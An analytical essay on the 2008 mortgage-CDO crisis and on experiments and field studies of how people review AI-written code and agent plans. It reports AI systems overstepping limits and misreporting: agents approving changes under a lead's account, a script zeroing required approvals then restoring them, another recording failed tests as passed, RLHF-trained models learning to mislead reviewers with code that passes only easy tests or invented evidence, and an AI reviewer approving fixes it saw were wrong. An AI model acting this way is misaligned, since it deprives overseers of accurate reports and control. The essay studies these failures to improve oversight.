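William Black, a lawyer and former bank regulator, argues in New Economic Perspectives that lenders committed fraud on an enormous scale and that the loans' buyers chose not to notice. He says lenders made "liar's loans" without checking borrowers' incomes, pressed appraisers to overvalue homes, and gave buyers false assurances about the loans. Senior officers at both the lenders and the buyers could get rich because the loans produced immediate profits while reserves against future losses fell to record lows.

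Black cites a 2006 warning from MARI, a firm that tracked mortgage fraud. A MARI customer had compared 100 loans with the borrowers' tax records and found that 90 percent of the borrowers had overstated their income by at least 5 percent, and almost 60 percent by more than 50 percent. Black also cites Richard Bowen's testimony about Citigroup. Bowen's underwriters had rejected 716 loans in a pool that Merrill Lynch was selling. A senior risk officer changed 260 of those rejections to approvals, and Citigroup bought the pool. Bowen said that after he complained, he went from supervising 220 people to two.

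According to Bowen's testimony, the underwriters had read the files and reached the right answer, so the approvals did not result from a failure of understanding. Black's estimate that more than two million fraudulent loans were made across the market in 2006 is much less secure. He applies the 90 percent figure to all of that year's liar's loans, but the figure comes from only 100 loans that one company had checked.

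Foote and colleagues would answer that investors could see from the codes when nobody had checked a borrower's income, and that investors expected some exaggeration. That is a fair answer about stated incomes, but it doesn't cover the Citigroup pool, because later investors had no code showing that a manager had overruled the underwriters.

They also argue that firms could not have knowingly cheated investors, because the firms closest to the mortgage business lost the most. By June 2008, Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion, UBS $38.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion. This argument is weaker against Black, who believes officers enriched themselves at their own firms' expense.

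The Lehman forecast is a better objection. Lehman's analysts estimated roughly how much subprime loans would lose if house prices fell, so hidden fraud probably added little to the losses that such a fall would have caused anyway. Fraud could still have done great harm by pushing house prices up, as Black believes it did.

Black also quotes an episode that supports ignorance as the cause. Between 2005 and 2007, the Citigroup unit that turned mortgages into securities saw the share of borrowers who defaulted within a few months rise from 2 percent to 5 or 6 percent. It bought fewer loans and checked them more carefully, but did not tell the CDO desk. In March or April 2007 the desk bought more mortgage securities because it thought they had become cheap.

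Black attributes such ignorance to dishonesty, because honest bosses would have spread the warnings. Ordinary poor communication could also explain it, and the episode doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, the CDO desk lacked information its colleagues had, and sharing that information might have prevented some of the losses.

Where fraud is the problem, the remedy is to check a sample of loans against tax records, protect people like Bowen, and prosecute the officers responsible. Making banks keep part of the risk, as the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires for certain mortgages, would have achieved less. Foote and colleagues calculate that if lenders had kept 5 percent of the $791 billion of subprime loans they made in 2006 and 2007, they would have lost about $14 billion in total, and eight firms each lost more than that on mortgages anyway.

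### A model that specialists distrusted and kept using

Some people who worked with CDOs every day thought the standard model was bad. The model belonged to the Gaussian copula family, which includes Vasicek's formula. *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) draws on 114 interviews, including 29 with "quants", the specialists who build such models. MacKenzie and Spears gave most weight to the eight quants interviewed before the crisis, because hindsight could not have affected their answers. Five of the eight gave an opinion of the model, and four of those five disliked it, including two who had made important contributions to it.

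They mainly complained that the model did not fit market prices. It assumed one level of correlation for the whole pool, so the price of every tranche of a CDO should have implied the same correlation. But to match market prices, traders always had to enter a higher correlation for the super-senior tranche than for the middle ones. One quant called the model "fundamentally flawed" and another described it as a way for everyone to agree on a price.

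That agreement was useful because CDOs were hard to compare. It let traders at different firms negotiate over the correlation that a price implied. If they agreed on a correlation of 12 percent in the evening and the market moved overnight, they could enter 12 percent again in the morning and get a new price that both accepted.

The model also affected traders' pay. Suppose a bank sells a ten-year deal for $100 million and its model values the deal at $95 million. If the auditors accept the model, the bank can record a $5 million profit immediately, and the trader's bonus for that year reflects it. Otherwise the bank may have to spread the profit over ten years, at $500,000 a year, and almost every trader would have left by the end of that period. Auditors and risk departments were more likely to accept a model that other banks used. They could also check the bank's prices against a monthly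 survey of its competitors.

A trader with a better model would have had trouble using it. The trades it recommended to limit risk would have looked wrong to the risk department and might have lost money for years while everyone else used the old model. Even JPMorgan, whose quants developed the standard version, began using that version internally only a year later, because everyone else had adopted it.

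MacKenzie and Spears show that a whole market can keep using a model that its experts distrust, but not that these experts expected triple-A mortgage CDOs to fail. The quants mostly objected that the model fitted prices badly and gave no reliable way to hedge, and someone could hold both objections and still consider a super-senior tranche safe. Five opinions are also a small sample, and a brief crisis in the CDO market in 2005 may have influenced them.

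Still, educating individual traders would not have solved this problem, because each had good reason to use the same model as everyone else. Auditors or regulators could have changed this incentive for the whole market at once, for example by making banks record the profit from a deal over its full life.

### What the short sellers looked at

A few investors made fortunes betting against mortgage securities, mostly with credit default swaps. John Paulson's hedge fund made $15 billion. Paulson and his colleague Paolo Pellegrini had never traded mortgages, and they began with a simple history of house prices. After inflation, prices had risen 1.4 percent a year from 1975 to 2000, then more than 7 percent a year until 2005. They concluded that prices would have to fall almost 40 percent to return to the old trend.

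Those two growth rates imply a fall of only about 24 percent, so the estimate must also have depended on something else. But even a 24 percent fall is much worse than the fall of about 14 percent in Lehman's meltdown scenario. Paulson told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that, according to his research, losses would wipe out the BBB tranches even if house prices only stopped rising.

Steve Eisman, who ran a fund at FrontPoint Partners, looked at how borrowers paid their loans. He told the Commission that the system worked only "as long as everyone could refinance". Michael Burry, a doctor turned fund manager, noticed that house prices had risen much faster than incomes. Many subprime loans had a low interest rate for two years, so he expected trouble when those borrowers needed new loans. He also read dozens of prospectuses in full and searched hundreds more for the worst pools.

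Burry therefore did the reading that approvers had skipped, but Paulson's main insight came from a chart that any approver could have drawn. Both men asked what had to stay true for borrowers to keep paying. The approvers at banks and rating agencies mostly relied on ratings or on data from good years. Technical knowledge of mortgages offered little protection. Paulson's pitch failed to impress one potential investor because the leading mortgage specialists were far more optimistic.

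The short sellers also earned money by finding weaknesses, while a banker or rating analyst who found one could lose a deal. Their success shows that outsiders could discover the problem from public information, but it makes the discovery look easier than it was. People remember Paulson and Burry because they timed their bets well. An investor who made the same bet several years earlier would have paid fees while prices kept rising. A bank could copy part of the short sellers' advantage by paying someone to find reasons to reject a deal.

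### Where better understanding would have helped

The best evidence that ignorance caused losses comes from Foote and colleagues' own account of CDOs. They report that banks, like the rating agencies, kept their mortgage analysts and CDO analysts apart. The mortgage analysts could lower house prices in their models and see defaults rise across the country at once, but the CDO analysts' method did not let them do this.

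Mortgage analysts at UBS published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the BBB tranches of subprime securities, while the bank was creating and buying CDOs made from such tranches. Foote and colleagues cannot explain why nobody connected the analysts' findings to the bank's CDO business. They suggest that people who saw the danger had no reason to speak up, or that nobody listened, so the information problem may have been between departments of the same bank.

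The Lehman forecast shows how much the connection mattered. It gave the meltdown scenario a 5 percent chance and predicted massive losses in that scenario on all but the highest-rated tranches of mortgage securities. The BBB tranches would then have failed together, and a CDO made from them would have lost nearly everything, including its triple-A tranches. That 5 percent chance is 50 times the 0.1 percent that Hull allows a triple-A bond over five years.

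An approver who shared Lehman's optimism about house prices could therefore still have had good reason to reject the CDO's rating. Accepting the rating meant believing that the chance of such a fall was at most about one in a thousand.

The Morgan Stanley group responsible for the bank's loss on super-senior tranches had expected the mortgage market to collapse, so optimism about house prices cannot explain the loss.

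## Experiments on people who approve AI-written plans and code

Researchers can test how well people understand and check AI output. They give similar people the same task, some with AI and some without, and count who understands the result, or they hide known faults in a program and count who finds them. The 2008 approvals can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun a rating committee's vote to see whether members who understood the CDO would have rejected it.

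Most of these experiments last an hour or two and use students or paid strangers, who lose little or nothing if they approve a bad program. The programs are a few hundred lines long at most, and several of the AI models are now well out of date. A company therefore can't use these studies to estimate its own error rate, but the differences between groups within one experiment are more informative.

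### Whether people understand the code they accept

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports a randomized experiment with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks. Half of them could use an assistant based on the model GPT-4o, which would write the whole solution if asked. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to confirm that the other half worked without AI, because about a third of the no-AI group in an early trial had used it anyway.

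Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. According to Anthropic, the people who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, a fairly large gap of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average, although four of the 26 people without it failed to finish the second task. How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

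| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check or fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

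The groups are very small, and people chose their own habits, so the more curious programmers may have both asked more and learned more. All six people in the first and last rows handed in code that the assistant had written, and a manager who saw only the finished code could not have told which two had gone on to study it.

The quiz covered the library in general, not the programs people had just submitted. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested people on their own programs. They had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The researchers then asked each student 12 questions about that student's program.

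Students with the agent finished faster and their games met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. Both groups then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did little better at this, even though they started from better programs. Among the agent users, beginners submitted programs as accurate as those of experienced students but understood them less well.

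Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering, argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that programmers who didn't understand a system would generally fail to change it, so a working program used to be decent evidence that its author understood it. If an AI system writes a change that passes the automatic tests, the reviewer can approve it without discovering that they haven't understood it.

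Balepur and colleagues used four types of question, and the agent users did clearly worse on the three types about what was in the code and what it was for. The researchers did not find the same deficit on the fourth type, questions about how the website would behave if someone altered a given piece of code. This result is more reassuring because, of the four types, these questions are the closest to what an approver needs to know. But each student answered only about three of them, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

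Smaller studies have found no effect. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), 15 people worked on an existing program with and without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Eight understood the program less well with Copilot and seven understood it better. With so few people, even a moderate effect could go unnoticed. Another possibility is that AI harms people's understanding of new code more than their understanding of the older system around it.

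*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes an experiment that put people in a situation closer to a reviewer's. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short piece of Java code by hand and another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted four or five small faults in each piece, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and asked the participants to find them.

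| | Code written by hand | Code written with AI | Code never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time per fault, adjusted for differences between people and tasks | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marked "faults" that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The difference in time between the first two columns is barely statistically significant. AI saved about ten minutes of programming per task and added about half a minute to the search for faults, so using it was worthwhile on pieces of code this small.

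The last column matters more for approval, because a reviewer often wrote neither the code nor the prompts. People in that position missed a third of the faults in one short piece of code, even though they knew it contained some. Someone approving a change in ordinary work does not know whether it has any faults.

Participants who rated their understanding of their code higher found faults faster, so they had some sense of how well they understood it. Yet 18 of the 33 who gave ratings said they understood the AI-assisted code as well as their own. One described checking the AI's code as "tests pass, zap, done", and ten admitted that they had checked it only superficially.

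People also feel less ownership of AI-written code. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment with 55 students in which those who used ChatGPT regarded 45 percent of their submitted code as their own, compared with 81 percent for those who did not. A person who thinks of half a program as someone else's work may be less willing to take responsibility for it, although feeling ownership and taking responsibility are not the same.

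### Whether a label makes reviewers careless

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In its simplest form, it would lead reviewers to judge code less strictly because they believed a machine had helped write it. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, found no sign of this among 447 engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed the same four code snippets, randomly labelled as written with or without AI and by a junior or very senior engineer.

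The AI label had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author. But reviewers rated identical code modestly higher for quality, readability and security (by roughly 0.15 on a standardized scale) when it was labeled as a senior engineer's work.

Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, which may explain why the AI label made no difference. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company, where only reviewers who had not adopted AI thought less of authors who used it.

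Three of the four snippets contained planted bugs, and some reviewers left no comments on them. Partway through the study, the researchers began requiring each new participant to leave at least one comment. They analyzed ratings and the number of comments but not how many bugs reviewers found, so the study can't show whether the rule improved the reviews or only increased the number of comments.

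*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60 percent longer looking at the labeled passages when the code was complex. Smaller eye movements would have suggested closer reading, but participants' eye movements were no smaller. The study did not score the faults that participants found, so the extra time could reflect more care or more difficulty.

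Both experiments suggest that an AI label by itself doesn't make professionals careless. They can't show whether faults written by AI are harder to spot, because people wrote nearly all the code.

### Approving an agent's plan

A plan that reads well may still fail. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people recruited online to work with an AI assistant on six simulated everyday tasks. The assistant, based on the old model GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The researchers chose three tasks for which its plan was flawed and three for which it was sound.

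Some participants could edit the plan, and some could correct each step as the assistant carried it out. Sixty-three could do neither and only had to say whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The table shows their answers and how often the assistant then succeeded.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
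| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86 percent of these people trusted the flawed plans and 87 percent trusted the sound ones, so their approval was almost no help in telling flawed plans from sound ones.

In the currency task, a small flaw in the plan was enough to make it fail. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and also to sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. About half of these participants still trusted the result after the assistant had finished.

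There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. This group could not change anything, so its members had little reason to study the plans, and the bonus for a good plan or a correct result was only five pence. A flawed plan could also work, as the credit card task shows, and then trusting it did no harm. Nobody judged plans written by a person, so the experiment can't separate automation bias from the ordinary difficulty of judging a plan.

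Giving people the power to edit helped less than He and colleagues expected. In the currency task, the success rate rose from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. But people also damaged sound plans. When the assistant ran the alarm task without supervision, it succeeded 95 percent of the time with its own plan and 75 percent of the time with plans that people had been free to edit. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, and participants found the work more demanding. The rules on effective challenge require competence as well as the power to get something changed, and these participants had been given only the power.

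Step-by-step approval did better in one case, the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. When people could correct each step, the success rate rose from 6 percent to 23 percent, though most trips still failed. People could compare an actual itinerary with the request, which is easier than imagining how a plan might go wrong.

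He and colleagues measured trust but not how well people understood the plans, and Balepur and colleagues tested understanding without asking anyone to approve a faulty program. So neither study can show that people approve bad work because they don't understand it. Whether that happened in 2008 is also hard to establish. In October, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey about AI-written pull requests, still called for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among reviewers.

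### How output can become more convincing without becoming more correct

Developers often train AI models on human approval. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. If the raters miss certain errors, the training can favor answers that contain them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that a model can learn to mislead reviewers without anyone intending it. In one experiment, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether each short program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. After the model's training, the share of its programs that the students approved rose by 14 percentage points, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points.

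The cause was the kind of test the students wrote. In a pilot, evaluators had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate them, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. For example, a program meant to find the middle value of a list might give the wrong answer whenever the list has an even number of entries. A reviewer who tried it on two lists of three numbers would see two correct answers and approve it. After training, the model wrote more programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the students thought of. Its programs were also less readable and had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

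ABN Amro deliberately searched for inputs that would get its CPDO through S&P's rating test. The model's training led to similar behavior without requiring intent, because it rewarded whatever passed.

Wen and colleagues built a weakness into the reward for the programs, since two easy tests are a poor measure of correctness. But they also trained a model to answer questions about long texts, using a reward based on the public's votes between competing chatbots, which was a widely accepted source of feedback. The share of wrong answers that people accepted still rose, from 47 to 70 percent. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and readers had only three minutes to check it.

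The models were small even for 2024, so the result doesn't show how often today's systems mislead their reviewers. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the size of the model. It requires only that winning approval is easier than being correct. Special training isn't always necessary either. Most people in He and colleagues' experiment trusted the flawed plans, although nobody had trained GPT-3.5 to satisfy them in particular.

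### What helps people approve better

The evidence on whether explanations help people understand AI-written code is mixed. The five people in Shen and Tamkin's study who asked the assistant to explain its code did well on the quiz. But in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the agent showed students every edit and summarized what it had done, and they still understood their programs less well than students who had written the code themselves. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64 percent on the questions, no better than those who had pasted in the task description. People may ask for an explanation because they are curious or because they are lost, so neither group's score shows the effect of the explanations alone.

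The seven students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78 percent, and the six who let edits through automatically averaged 62 percent. The first group had also scored higher on a web programming test beforehand, 71 percent to 60, which may account for some of the difference. Students who wrote their own code averaged higher than both groups.

**Time and prediction.** The eye-tracking study suggests that extra time is unlikely to help much unless reviewers know what to do with it. Making reviewers predict what a program will do before they see it run is more promising. Balepur and colleagues asked questions of this kind about altered code and showed that software can generate them automatically for each program. However, they used the questions to measure understanding afterward and did not test whether having to answer them improves reviewers' decisions.

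A second AI system can review the work before a person does. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who carried out 72 reviews of programs with planted problems. The developers worked either without help, with a review written by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted problem and that they believed an AI had written.

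With GPT-4's help, the developers found a median of 50 percent of the planted problems, the same as without it. GPT-4 had already flagged 42 percent on average, and the developers added very little. They kept 89 percent of its comments. Together, they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 when they worked without it. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring automation bias directly. The developers accepted little that was false, but they mostly stopped searching in places GPT-4 had not flagged. One error GPT-4 missed was a conversion to hexadecimal (base 16) that used base 8.

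The reviews did not save time either. Developers took 42 minutes on average when they worked alone and 56 with GPT-4, although the difference was not statistically significant. Developers given the complete review usually reported all of the planted problems. A good enough critic can therefore help a great deal, but the person may then add little. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the developer has written one, but they did not test this order.

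AI critics have improved since GPT-4, but unevenly. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), the AI model Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run. It did much worse on bugs that only someone who knew the business would recognize, where detection rates for individual bugs ranged from 0 to 100 percent. One faulty function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five runs, Claude flagged a problem with how the data was sorted, missed the wrong method, and reported that the program was correct. No critic can be expected to catch such an error unless someone has written down which method the company uses.

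A critic can also notice a defect and approve the work anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested recent Claude models on software fixes that looked right but were wrong. At a high effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong fixes, and it described the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have accepted them because it judged that the task did not require the behavior the fixes lacked. A person who read only the verdicts would not have learned of these defects, much as someone who knew only that JPMorgan had approved its VaR model would not have learned of the reviewers' doubts about the spreadsheets.

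**Tests written by someone else.** Wen and colleagues identified the wrong programs their students had approved by using much larger sets of tests, which other people had already written for the same problems with no time limit. Those tests exposed errors that the students' own two or three had missed. The students did not see the larger sets, so the experiment doesn't measure how much these tests would have improved their decisions. But a reviewer with such tests could have rejected a wrong program without understanding all of it. The tests must come from someone who knows what the program is for and did not write it, and they work best if the developers have not also used them to train the model.

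## How AI-written code is approved in working software teams

In a working team, a person can stop an AI-written change at several points before it reaches users. The table lists these points in order, from the first instruction to release, although many teams skip or automate some of them.

| Step | What happens | What a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A programmer describes the change, and the AI agent may propose a plan | The plan, if there is one |
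| Writing | The agent edits files and runs commands | Individual commands, unless the user has turned these requests off |
| Pull request | The agent submits the change with a summary | Nothing |
| Automated checks | Tests run, and other AI systems may comment | Nothing |
| Review | Someone looks at the code, the summary or an AI system's review | The pull request |
| Merge | The change joins the main program | Often nothing, because a script can merge after approval |
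| Release | Some or all users get the new version | The release, in some companies |

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a typical change at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. The 922-line change came from an engineer's account and had markers showing that an AI agent had worked on it. Another engineer's account approved the final version, the required tests passed, and about 40 seconds later the technical lead's account merged it. The record shows which accounts acted, on which version and when, but not who decided to approve or merge the change.

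### Permission requests

Coding agents run commands, some of which can delete files or send data outside the company. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. The figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

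In an experiment that Anthropic paid for, 1,053 professional testers each got a request to run a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent), and the testers caught only six that it missed. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

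Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But the commands were clearly dangerous, so most testers who approved them had probably stopped reading. A lack of knowledge doesn't easily explain the drop during a session.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, a much higher rate than for commands. People usually know what they want from a project, which may make a plan easier to judge than a command. But some users may just be changing their minds, and Anthropic does not report whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones. In He and colleagues' experiment, people trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones.

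Many users had stopped approving commands one at a time. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off, and almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approved certain commands in advance. In August, Anthropic began letting the automated check decide by default for individual and team subscribers, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For routine work, often no one now has to approve what the agent has done until the pull request.

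### Who looks at AI-written pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to fairly popular public projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and review code. Of these, 61 percent had received no review from a person or an AI system, and a person took part in reviewing only 16 percent.

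These numbers make AI-written code look unusually neglected, but the difference mostly disappears in projects that received pull requests from both agents and people.

| Review received | Submitted by agents | Submitted by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI systems only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In these projects, people were about equally likely to review pull requests from AI agents and from other people. About 26 percent of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with less than 2 percent of human comments on people's pull requests. The remaining comments ranged from detailed criticism to a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so a human review may not have involved much reading.

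*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed a different set of public projects over time and counted only merged changes. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' changes were merged without human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12 percent, slightly below the 14 percent for people's changes. Review also became slower. The median agent change took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026, while the median for people's changes rose from about five hours to eight.

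How many of these reviews were independent depends on whether the person who instructed the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. In the average project, that person was the only human reviewer of 40 percent of the agents' merged changes, and someone else took part in reviewing another 25 percent. For changes written by people, someone other than the author took part in reviewing 48 percent. Agents' changes therefore got more independent review than people's if the person who gave the instructions counts as an independent reviewer (about 66 percent against 48), but about half as much if that person counts as the author.

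The second way of counting is better for judging separation of duties. The person who wrote the prompt knows what the change is for, which helps in reviewing it, but usually wants it merged and so has more reason than a second reviewer to overlook a problem.

Individual reviewers may also become less strict with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents during seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between the earliest and latest tenths of the reviews. The agents' code changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell.

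Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation for the rise in approval, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to complain about, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone read as carefully as before. Agents also received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure whether their code improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) finds a similar rise in approval but uses the same dataset, so it adds little independent support.

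Both results could be correct, although Agarwal and colleagues see a conflict between this one and their own. The two studies measured different things over mostly different months. More projects could have started reviewing agents' changes while experienced reviewers made fewer comments on each one. Neither study can show how well anyone understood the code.

### Larger changes and more of them

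Reviewers seem to treat large AI-written changes with some caution. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged larger agent changes less often. Most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, from duplicates, or from failed builds and tests. An abandoned pull request does no direct harm to the program, but it doesn't show that anyone found a fault, since the change may have been too long to be worth reviewing.

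In a survey of 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most respondents said they had less initial trust in AI-written pull requests. They said they put more weight on the size of the change and the expertise of the person who wrote the prompt. Data on actual decisions also suggest that the submitter matters. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analyzed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes were the strongest predictors of whether a project merged a change, for both human-written and agent-written code. Judging the submitter is much quicker than judging the code, and may be sensible if that person has checked the code.

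AI-written code can also take more work to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Engineers at Salesforce say that reviewers of large pull requests must work out the purpose of a change from the code itself, and the company has built its own tool for this problem.

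The growing number of changes is probably a bigger burden than the extra rounds. At Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 as AI came to write more than 80 percent of new code. If each change needed 15 minutes of review, the daily total would rise from 7.5 hours to 18.5. Incidents rose roughly in proportion to changes, which suggests that each change was about as risky as before, although customers would still have had more incidents.

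Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites a less favorable figure from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers. The company found that code churn, roughly the amount of code that teams soon rewrite or delete, rose by 861 percent as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it has a commercial interest in showing that teams need measuring. Churn is also an ambiguous sign of quality, since a team may rewrite more code simply because rewriting now takes less effort.

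### What an auditor can check

Companies that handle confidential data often pay for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside accounting firm reports on their security controls. One criterion requires the company to authorize, test, approve and carry out changes in a controlled way. An auditor usually samples changes and asks for each one's request ticket, approval and test results, along with evidence that different people wrote and approved it. The table lists questions that Manji expects an auditor to ask about a change, with the records GitHub can supply.

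| Question | What the record shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved it? | An account and a time | Whether a person or an agent decided |
| Did the team merge the version it approved? | The version named in the approval | Whether anyone reviewed the combined change as closely as its parts |
| Did the tests pass first? | The result and its time | What the tests covered at that time |
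| Did anyone bypass the process? | The current settings | Earlier settings |
| Who merged it? | An account and a time | Who gave the instruction |

None of these records shows whether the approver understood the change. An auditor might be suspicious if someone approved 900 lines within a minute, but an hour between the request and the approval wouldn't prove that the reviewer had spent it reading the code.

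Bashi AI's records don't show that a person approved every change. Manji, the technical lead of its three-person engineering team, studied the team's merges while preparing for a SOC 2 audit. From 3 to 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into the main program, not counting routine bot updates. All had passed the required test and had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. An agent had also worked on at least 57 of those 71. If an auditor picked 25 of the 263 merges at random, about seven would have only an approval submitted by an agent, and all 25 would look correct.

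Manji used some of these approvals to pass on a decision already made, and others to leave the decision to the agent. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell how many of the changes a human decided on.

The same account could also change the rules. On 29 September, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change, and restored the rule ten seconds later. Two days later, with the rules suspended for an emergency, another script read the wrong status and recorded four merges as having passed their tests, when three had failed and the fourth had not been tested. Anyone relying on the team's log would have been misled about the test results.

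Separate accounts for agents would fix part of this problem, and Manji recommends them along with a rule that only approvals from people count. An auditor could then tell that a person had approved a change, but not whether that person had understood it. One of Bashi AI's two other engineers said that AI agents read the code and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer checked their findings before deciding. Both engineers thought their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values.

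This evidence comes from one small company, and Manji both ran the process and wrote the study. But it shows why public data can miss approvals by agents. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) could identify an agent account as the approver in only 0.24 percent of merged pull requests. In most of those cases, a person had already completed a review and a bot only carried out the merge. Their method depended on agents having recognizable accounts, so it would have counted Manji's agents as Manji. Openly automated approval may also become more common, because GitHub has let its own AI reviewer's approvals count toward a project's required number since September 2026.

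### Incidents linked to AI-assisted changes

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon had held a meeting about recent outages of its shopping site, some of them related to AI-assisted changes. An Amazon executive reportedly wrote in an email that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to approve such changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). The *Financial Times* also saw two versions of a document for the meeting. According to Fortune (2026), the first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and someone removed the reference before the meeting.

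Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The executive may have proposed such a rule, but there is no good evidence that it took effect. Part of the confusion may come from a separate measure. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes reports that, for three months, engineers working on the affected systems needed extra approvals for critical changes in general.

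Amazon accepts that an AI tool contributed to one of the March incidents. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says none of the incidents involved AI-written code. If so, a second approver who knew the wiki was outdated could have helped, but reading the code more closely might not have revealed the problem.

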